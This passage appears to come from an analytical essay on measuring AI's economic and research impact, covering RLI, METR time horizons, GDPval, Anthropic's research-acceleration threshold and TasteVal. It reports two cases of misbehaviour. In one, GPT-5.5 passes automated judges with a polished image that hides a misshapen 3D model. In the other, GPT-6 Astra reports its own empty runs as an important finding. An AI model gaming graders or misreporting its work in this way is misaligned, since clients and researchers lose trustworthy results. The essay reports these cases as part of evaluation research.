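Three judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The judges agreed 94% of the time at launch, but high agreement is easy to reach when almost every project fails. The best system, an agent called Manus, produced acceptable work on six projects, or 2.5%. Those projects were worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so its successes were mostly on cheaper projects.

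*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports mid-2026 scores of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Part of the increase since the benchmark's launch comes from more time and software rather than better models. Brand and Burnham note that the first systems had only an hour per project and little of the relevant software. By mid-2026 each model had up to 24 hours and a desktop with more than 30 professional applications. Even so, the three models worked under similar conditions, and the highest score is 2.5 times the lowest.

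### A ring, from brief to verdict

In one RLI project, a client has an engagement ring with an emerald-cut (rectangular) stone and wants to see it with a marquise-cut (pointed oval) stone. The freelancer gets a photograph of the original ring and a table of its specifications, and has to deliver a new 3D model and realistic pictures of the ring in rose gold and yellow gold.

By the time an AI receives this brief, the client has made most of the decisions. A customer in a jeweller's shop might say only that the ring looked old-fashioned. The jeweller would have to work out whether the trouble was the stone, the setting or the metal, suggest alternatives, measure the ring, and find out what the customer could spend. After seeing the first pictures, the customer might ask for something different. None of this is part of the project. The AI receives a single set of instructions and a list of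 file formats that the judges can open, and it has nobody to ask.

The AI builds a 3D model in a program such as Blender or FreeCAD and produces the pictures from it. A second AI then criticises the work as a demanding client would, and the first revises it until the critic is satisfied or the project reaches its spending limit, which was $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models.

The Center for AI Safety considers Fable 5's ring much better than those of earlier models. But the prongs, the small claws that hold the stone, are rounded in a way that looks careless to a professional. A client wouldn't accept the design as finished work, so the project counts as a failure, just as an empty file would. To show this kind of improvement, Mazeika and colleagues also publish a relative rating based on which of two AIs came closer to completing a project.

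People have to make these judgments because AI judges are still too easily fooled. For another project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A judge can discover this only by opening the 3D model in the right software. When the Center tried an automated judge, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%. The automated judge still ranked the AI models almost correctly, so it could be useful for comparing them. But a developer who used its verdicts as a reward would train a model to produce convincing fakes. The RLI is therefore a fairly good test of a finished system but, for now, a poor basis for an ML problem.

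### METR's time horizon: how long a task can be

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures their ability by the length of the tasks they can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software and research engineering tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and calculated how each model's success rate fell as the tasks got longer. The 50% time horizon is the human working time at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours, and more of the shorter ones. The model may need only a few minutes for a two-hour task, so *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) warns that the horizon is not the time an agent can work unattended.

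METR chose the 170 tasks in its original suite to resemble work that would help with AI research, according to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). A program scores every task, so developers can train on similar tasks scored the same way. This makes the time horizon the closest of the three benchmarks to an ML problem.

Leading models such as OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and Kwa and colleagues found that the best horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In early 2026 METR (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Using the new estimates, *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, although its author expected a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Some models now have horizons above 16 hours. *The Customer Is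 the Builder* excludes these models from its trend lines, as METR's rule requires, presumably because too few of the tasks are long enough to measure them well.

There are good reasons to doubt that equal multiples of task length are equally hard for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Extending the trend to a working year may be unreliable for the same reason. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times a 16-hour horizon. If the trend held, reaching it would take about seven doublings, which is four years at the older rate or about two years at tenfold a year.

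Outside software, a task's length may not predict its difficulty for AI. On the RLI, the success rate stays flat or rises slightly as projects get longer. Models can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they can't reliably transcribe music or playtest a fast video game, though a professional does both quickly. So a time horizon of a month or a year wouldn't necessarily mean that AI could do most remote work.

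### What a perfect score would mean for growth

Workers in GDPval's 44 occupations earn $3 trillion a year, about a tenth of US GDP. If a model did all their work at no cost, the complements model, with an elasticity of 0.5, implies that output would rise by 11% if nobody changed jobs and by 23% if the workers moved to other tasks. Spread over ten years, these gains would add one or two percentage points a year to growth, while Cotra's threshold requires an increase of about 20 percentage points a year.

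Even this estimate is generous, because GDPval includes occupations in which up to 40% of the work isn't digital, and 30 tasks per occupation can't cover everything its workers do. On the other hand, wages understate how much some work, such as research, matters for growth. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think it is a mistake to choose tasks by share of GDP, since AI's effects are so uneven. Their benchmark leaves out government and real estate and concentrates on areas such as chip design, biology and AI research. That may be a better way to find a transformative task, but the benchmark's score is an even worse measure of how much of today's economy AI could take over.

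None of the three benchmarks includes physical work, where robots have recently improved fast. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) counts the tasks in five robot benchmarks on which the best system succeeds in at least four attempts out of five. Within three months, such tasks went from 25% of the total to 43%. The two highest-ranked systems are now general language models. But most tasks with real robots remain unsolved, and the robots are slow. Even if AI scored perfectly on the office benchmarks, people would still be the bottleneck in building, nursing and repair work.

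**Context and coordination.** Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval leaves out work that depends on unwritten knowledge, private data, proprietary software or talking to other people. Its tasks also come with full context, whereas employees often have to find out what the task is. To test the effect of missing context, they shortened the requests to 42% of their original length, removing details such as where in the files to find the data and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out what was missing.

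A newer benchmark gives models thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files from projects lasting several weeks. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the best model, Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks. The same model scores 79% on GDPval's public tasks. The scoring methods differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a gap this wide suggests that much of the difficulty of office work lies in sorting through this much material, which GDPval's tasks don't require.

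**Cost.** GPT-5 could produce a GDPval deliverable for less than a dollar, while an expert's time cost an average of $361. That is a ratio of 474, but it applies only if nobody checks the work. Patwardhan and colleagues also consider an expert who reviews the model's attempt and does the task personally if the attempt isn't good enough:

expected cost = M + R + (1 − w) × H

M is the cost of running the model, R is the cost of the review ($86 on average), w is the share of attempts that are good enough, and H is the cost of doing the task by hand. With M at GPT-5's price, the formula gives these results:

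| Share of attempts that are good enough | Expected cost per task | Times cheaper than an expert alone |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | $361 | 1.0 |
| 39% (GPT-5) | $307 | 1.2 |
| 74% | $181 | 2.0 |
| 100% | $87 | 4.2 |

Even if a model scored perfectly, the work would become only about four times cheaper, because an expert would still spend nearly two hours checking it. Larger savings would require people to trust the model enough to stop checking, or to check much faster. The calculation slightly understates the savings, since companies also review work by people.

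Running the model on RLI projects can be expensive. If Fable 5 succeeds on 15.8% of projects regardless of their price, and the average project costs $633 when a person does it, trying the model first saves an average of $100 in human work per project. A client would lose money if the average attempt cost more than that, even if checking the work were free, and the spending limit was $150 per attempt. The deployment clause covers only profitable uses, so a benchmark that ignores the price of an attempt can overstate how close a model is to being transformative.

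**Reliability.** Half of all attempts is a low standard for most jobs. According to tdko, a commenter on an online forum, GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 25 minutes at 80%. METR didn't design its suite to measure 99%, but we can make a rough estimate. One simple model gives each AI a half-life, as for a radioactive substance, so that every additional stretch of work carries the same risk of a fatal mistake:

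success rate = 0.5^(task length / 50% horizon)

For GPT-5, the half-life formula gives a time horizon of 44 minutes at 80% success and 2 minutes at 99%. The 80% figure is higher than the measured one, so the formula probably overestimates horizons. METR's usual curve, in which the odds of success fall steadily with the logarithm of task length, gives about 30 seconds at 99% when drawn through the two measured points. For a newer model with a 16-hour horizon at 50%, the half-life formula gives about 5 hours at 80% and 14 minutes at 99%.

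How much this matters depends on how easily someone can notice a failure. If a test reveals it, a company can let the model try again, and a 50% success rate may be quite profitable. Undetected failures are more serious. Experts classed about 3% of GPT-5's losing GDPval entries as catastrophic, for example because they contained a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so catastrophic failures occurred in nearly 2% of all tasks. If nobody caught these mistakes and each one cost $20,000, they would add about $366 to the average cost of a task, slightly more than it costs to hire the expert.

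### Why scores have risen faster than output

World growth hasn't accelerated, even though the top RLI score rose sixfold in less than a year and models now beat experts on most of GDPval's public tasks. Slow adoption explains some of this, but tests on ordinary work suggest there are other causes.

Epoch AI has proposed testing models on tasks that people regularly do in their jobs and judging the results by the standard their employer would apply. It has since done this with its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements for a human employee, but all of their submissions would still have needed revision or been unacceptable.

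Some of the mistakes were subtle. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models. Anyone using the results would have needed to notice the error, which requires much of the skill needed to run the experiment.

Newer models haven't changed the overall result. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the top two on Epoch AI's general capabilities index, and none met the standard for employees. The tasks come from a single research organisation, so the results are weak evidence about other fields, such as accountancy. But the staff know exactly what they need from the work, which is an advantage over judges who see only a brief.

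METR (2025) found a similar puzzle in software. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, yet in a randomised trial where many tasks were about that long, experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. METR suggested that models may be much better at work that a program can score than at work that also has to satisfy other people. If so, making a benchmark easier to score also makes it less representative of paid work.

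Hong and colleagues think that a model has limited economic effect on a task until it can do all of it, because until then someone still has to find and fix its mistakes. Once the model can do the whole task, the employer hands it over. They removed one task from their tests because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If they are right, an average score could rise from 30% to 65% with little effect on output, while a rise from 90% to 100% could have a large effect.

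Patwardhan and colleagues defend benchmarks by arguing that adoption and GDP figures can lag years or decades behind what a technology can do. Brand and Burnham criticize the tasks for being so self-contained, but still expect progress on them to accompany real usefulness. They compare the likely effect to that of coding agents on programmers, who now spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking.

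This is a good argument for using benchmarks to follow progress. A model that completes 16% of freelance projects can almost certainly do more paid work than one that completes 2.5%, and no growth statistic would have shown the difference within a year. The argument is much weaker for using any particular score as the threshold for transformative AI, because nobody has measured how scores relate to growth when growth is anywhere near 30%.

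Mazeika and colleagues suggest that a very high RLI score might show more than the ability to do the listed projects. An AI that could do all current remote work, without having been fitted to the test, would probably have general abilities and could also learn new jobs that a fixed list of tasks leaves out. But they point out that an AI with a perfect score might still be worse than people at the work they excluded, including managing projects and dealing with clients. Testing for these general abilities would require new work that the AI's developers had never seen, and judges who could tell whether the AI had done it well.

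## A threshold measured in the speed of AI research

Anthropic's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks include a threshold based on the speed of AI progress rather than economic growth. Like the growth definition, it is set as a multiple of the pace in a baseline period. The company reasons that AI able to automate AI research could make every other danger on its list arrive very quickly.

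Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, gives two ways to cross this threshold. One is a task. The models would have to be good enough to replace the company's "entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", at no more than about five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has occurred if both of these conditions hold:

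- "we observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". The comparison is with "the rate we'd expect" and also with "the fastest rate of extended progress" that the company has seen, in each case without significant contributions from AI to the research.
- The speed-up is plausibly "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering", and not to extra staff or computing power, so that the trend would probably lead to even more acceleration.

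Doubling the rate means making as much progress in one year as the baseline pace would produce in two. In the policy's example, a baseline year brings three times as much computation and three times the efficiency, a ninefold gain. A year at double the rate brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one. Anthropic warns that this is different from doubling researchers' productivity. In the equation economists use for ideas, with λ at 0.75, doubling the pace takes about 2.5 times the research effort.

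The baseline has changed since February, when the policy described AI that would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", according to the list of updates in Anthropic (2026). The July version gives no dates for the baseline. It excludes progress that AI contributed to significantly, which avoids the 2020 growth definition's problem with a moving baseline. "Extended" progress has to cover at least three generations of models, so one lucky release can't set the baseline. But someone now has to estimate how fast the company would progress without AI's help, because no record contains that figure.

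### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of the change was due to AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the data included scores for unreleased models and the dates when most employees could first use each model. METR didn't ask to test the unreleased models.

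Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In METR's main analysis, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

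An index of benchmarks has no natural unit, so whether a rise from 150 to 160 is as much progress as an earlier rise from 140 to 150 depends on how the statistician spaces the tasks. GWP doesn't have quite this problem. The choice of models also matters, since METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for this. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

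The distinction between a higher level and faster growth also applies to METR's graph. In *dprkay's Shortform*, forum commenter dprkay (2026) redrew the graph and found that the data fit quite well with a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope only 1.63 times the old one. METR had considered a jump with no change of slope, but thought the newest unreleased models made a lasting acceleration more likely. There are few models on either side of the break, so a few more releases could change these conclusions.

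### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause. It thought factors unrelated to AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. It called this judgment substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff didn't agree on the figure.

AI progress can also speed up in other ways. Epoch AI found that models trained to reason at length before answering brought a one-off jump in capability and then improved two to three times faster than other models, although one of its four measures showed no acceleration. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the largest factor in the speedup. Another said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now try far more of their ideas.

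Estimates of how much AI speeds up research vary widely depending on what they measure. In informal polls, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the code is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's total output. Kwa presents this as a personal view that others at METR dispute.

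| Measure | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Employees' own estimate of their speed | 12 |
| Code merged per day | 8 |
| A researcher's total output | More than 2 |
| Progress on the capability index | 1.9 |

The multiples understandably shrink down the table, since code is only part of research, and quick experiments may still have to wait for a training run or produce nothing useful. The policy's threshold applies to the bottom row, which is the hardest of the four to measure but the closest to what matters.

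Whether Anthropic has observed the doubling its policy requires could depend on the 80% figure. Suppose progress is twice as fast as before October 2025, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would then be 1.2 times the old one, and the actual pace is only about 1.7 times that. If AI's share stayed at 80%, progress would have to be about 2.7 times as fast as in METR's baseline period to be double the rate expected without AI. METR's range allows for that, but its central estimate is much lower.

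Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares the pace of research with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. Both calculations use the same estimate of the pace but compare it with different baselines.

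Readers can't settle the matter themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said these confidential details could help its competitors speed up. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and a list of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It admitted that the redactions leave readers relying on its judgment more than they ideally would.

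### "Observe or expect"

According to Anthropic's public risk report in August, AI had sped up the company's research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa describes a private version in which the company was more hesitant. Its central estimate was also just under a twofold speedup, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but an overall speedup above twofold seemed plausible to it. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

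A small change in method can decide whether the threshold is met, because the indicator is at 1.97 and the threshold is 2. At the start of November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its sale of shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. The company said it was relying on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

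Anthropic crossed its threshold without having to show that progress had already doubled. Like the deployment clause in the 2020 definition, the word "expect" allows a threshold to be met before the effect appears in any statistics. Nobody will ever observe the full use that the deployment clause assumes, but Anthropic's expectation is about future models, so in a year or two the company can compare it with what happened. The expectation can't be checked now, however, and the definition includes no deadline for the doubling and no required level of confidence.

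This looseness has advantages for a company deciding when to take precautions. If the company waits for conclusive measurements, the research may be moving too fast for the precautions to be ready. The loose wording also lets the company act without resolving the dispute between 1.4 and 1.9. But it is nearly useless to a forecaster who predicted the date of the doubling, because the date depends on when the company changed its mind.

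If the threshold is crossed, Anthropic plans to complete ambitious security projects meant to withstand the world's best-resourced attackers, keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, and examine its models systematically for dangerous aims. It also plans to publish progress reports and submit them to at least one outside reviewer. Some of these plans refer to goals in its safety roadmap, which the policy describes as public goals and not hard commitments. Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it can't promise to follow them alone. Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to pause development, though it remains free to do so.

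The company whose costs depend on the answer also decides whether it expects a doubling. An outside reviewer can limit that conflict of interest only to the extent that it can test the company's evidence. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The survey behind that conclusion had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse, and the argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

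### TasteVal: which experiment to run next

A task from the same field can be scored far more exactly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests whether a model can choose useful experiments and learn from the results. Its eight tasks include selecting training data, training language models and making models resist hostile prompts. The model under test describes each experiment to a separate coding agent, which writes the code, runs it on a single high-end chip and reports back. This cycle continues until the experiments have used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed.

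Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, at least two for each task, and took the best human attempt as the standard. They measure efficiency as

compute multiplier = chip time the expert needs to reach a score / chip time the model needs to reach it

If an expert finishes after 40 hours with a score the model reached after 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

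The multiplier took 14 months to double before December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. But in the same experiments, the quality of the final results, regardless of the time taken to reach them, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Research therefore appears to be accelerating if one measures the time taken, but not if one measures the quality of the results. A threshold that refers to "the rate of progress" has to specify which measure it uses.

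TasteVal comes close to being an ML problem. A program scores each submission on a continuous scale, usually within ten minutes, and a developer could train a model on similar tasks. (Jaffe and Sherburn keep theirs secret to prevent exactly that.) To get such a score, they had to leave out much of what makes research difficult:

- **Finding out what counts as success.** In four tasks, they hid the scoring method and the data for checking progress. The multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks the drop could be chance, and the comparison is harsh on the model because the experts had been able to see their scores.
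- **Working at full scale.** Leading companies train models on huge numbers of chips and run many experiments at once, in teams. TasteVal has one chip, one experiment at a time and no colleagues.
- **New ideas.** Among 540 of the models' submissions, none contained a component that didn't already exist in the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so the tasks may simply not call for invention, or not allow enough time for it.
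- **Choosing the problem.** The model receives a problem that people already consider worth solving.

Other tests suggest that models are weaker at choosing problems. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that in political science, the newest models design better studies than a leading scholar's published work but mostly fail to pick better questions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. Agreement with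 human researchers is an imperfect standard, since a model could be right when they are wrong, but seeing how each proposal turns out would take years.

A multiplier of 2.3 also applies only to the time that experiments take. If experiments take up half of a project's time and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project goes about 1.4 times as fast. Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, assuming that the skill improves as quickly in real laboratories as in their tasks. The model's median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and the result depends mostly on that assumption.

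### Research speed as a substitute for growth

Research speed responds to AI much earlier than world output does. Anthropic's employees use new models before the public can, and each new model gets a score within weeks. This is an advantage over a growth threshold for someone who fears that people could lose control of events while GDP still looks ordinary.

But the pace of research inside a company is a trade secret that very few people can see, whereas anyone can look up world growth, and economists can argue about how statisticians calculated it. Publishing evidence of the pace could also help competitors move faster, which is the danger the threshold is supposed to warn about. A public threshold would probably need inspectors with continuing access to several companies, as METR had to one.

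The threshold's link to the economy is a further assumption. Suppose that at the old pace of research, AI able to do all remote work was six years away. Doubling the pace cuts that to three years, and world growth could stay at 3% for all three. AI research employs so few people that automating it adds almost nothing to output directly. Nearly all of the growth has to come from what the research produces, and that growth depends on the same physical work, slow experiments and human bottlenecks as before. Anthropic has already declared its threshold met while world growth is close to 3%.

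A doubling is worrying mainly because it could compound. Three years at twice the baseline pace bring six years' worth of progress, but if the pace starts there and doubles every year, they bring fourteen (2 + 4 + 8). Cotra thinks that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration implies superintelligence within a year, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interprets METR's results in much the same way. METR found no shortage of computing power or data holding Anthropic back. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, write that METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that this could change soon.

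METR also cautions that the acceleration may be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, like those it uses to measure its own time horizon. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, says it is unclear how far the findings apply to more complex work. If the faster progress is mostly on gradable tasks, the pace could double again while AI still could not run a hospital ward or a building site, and the effect on world output could still be small.
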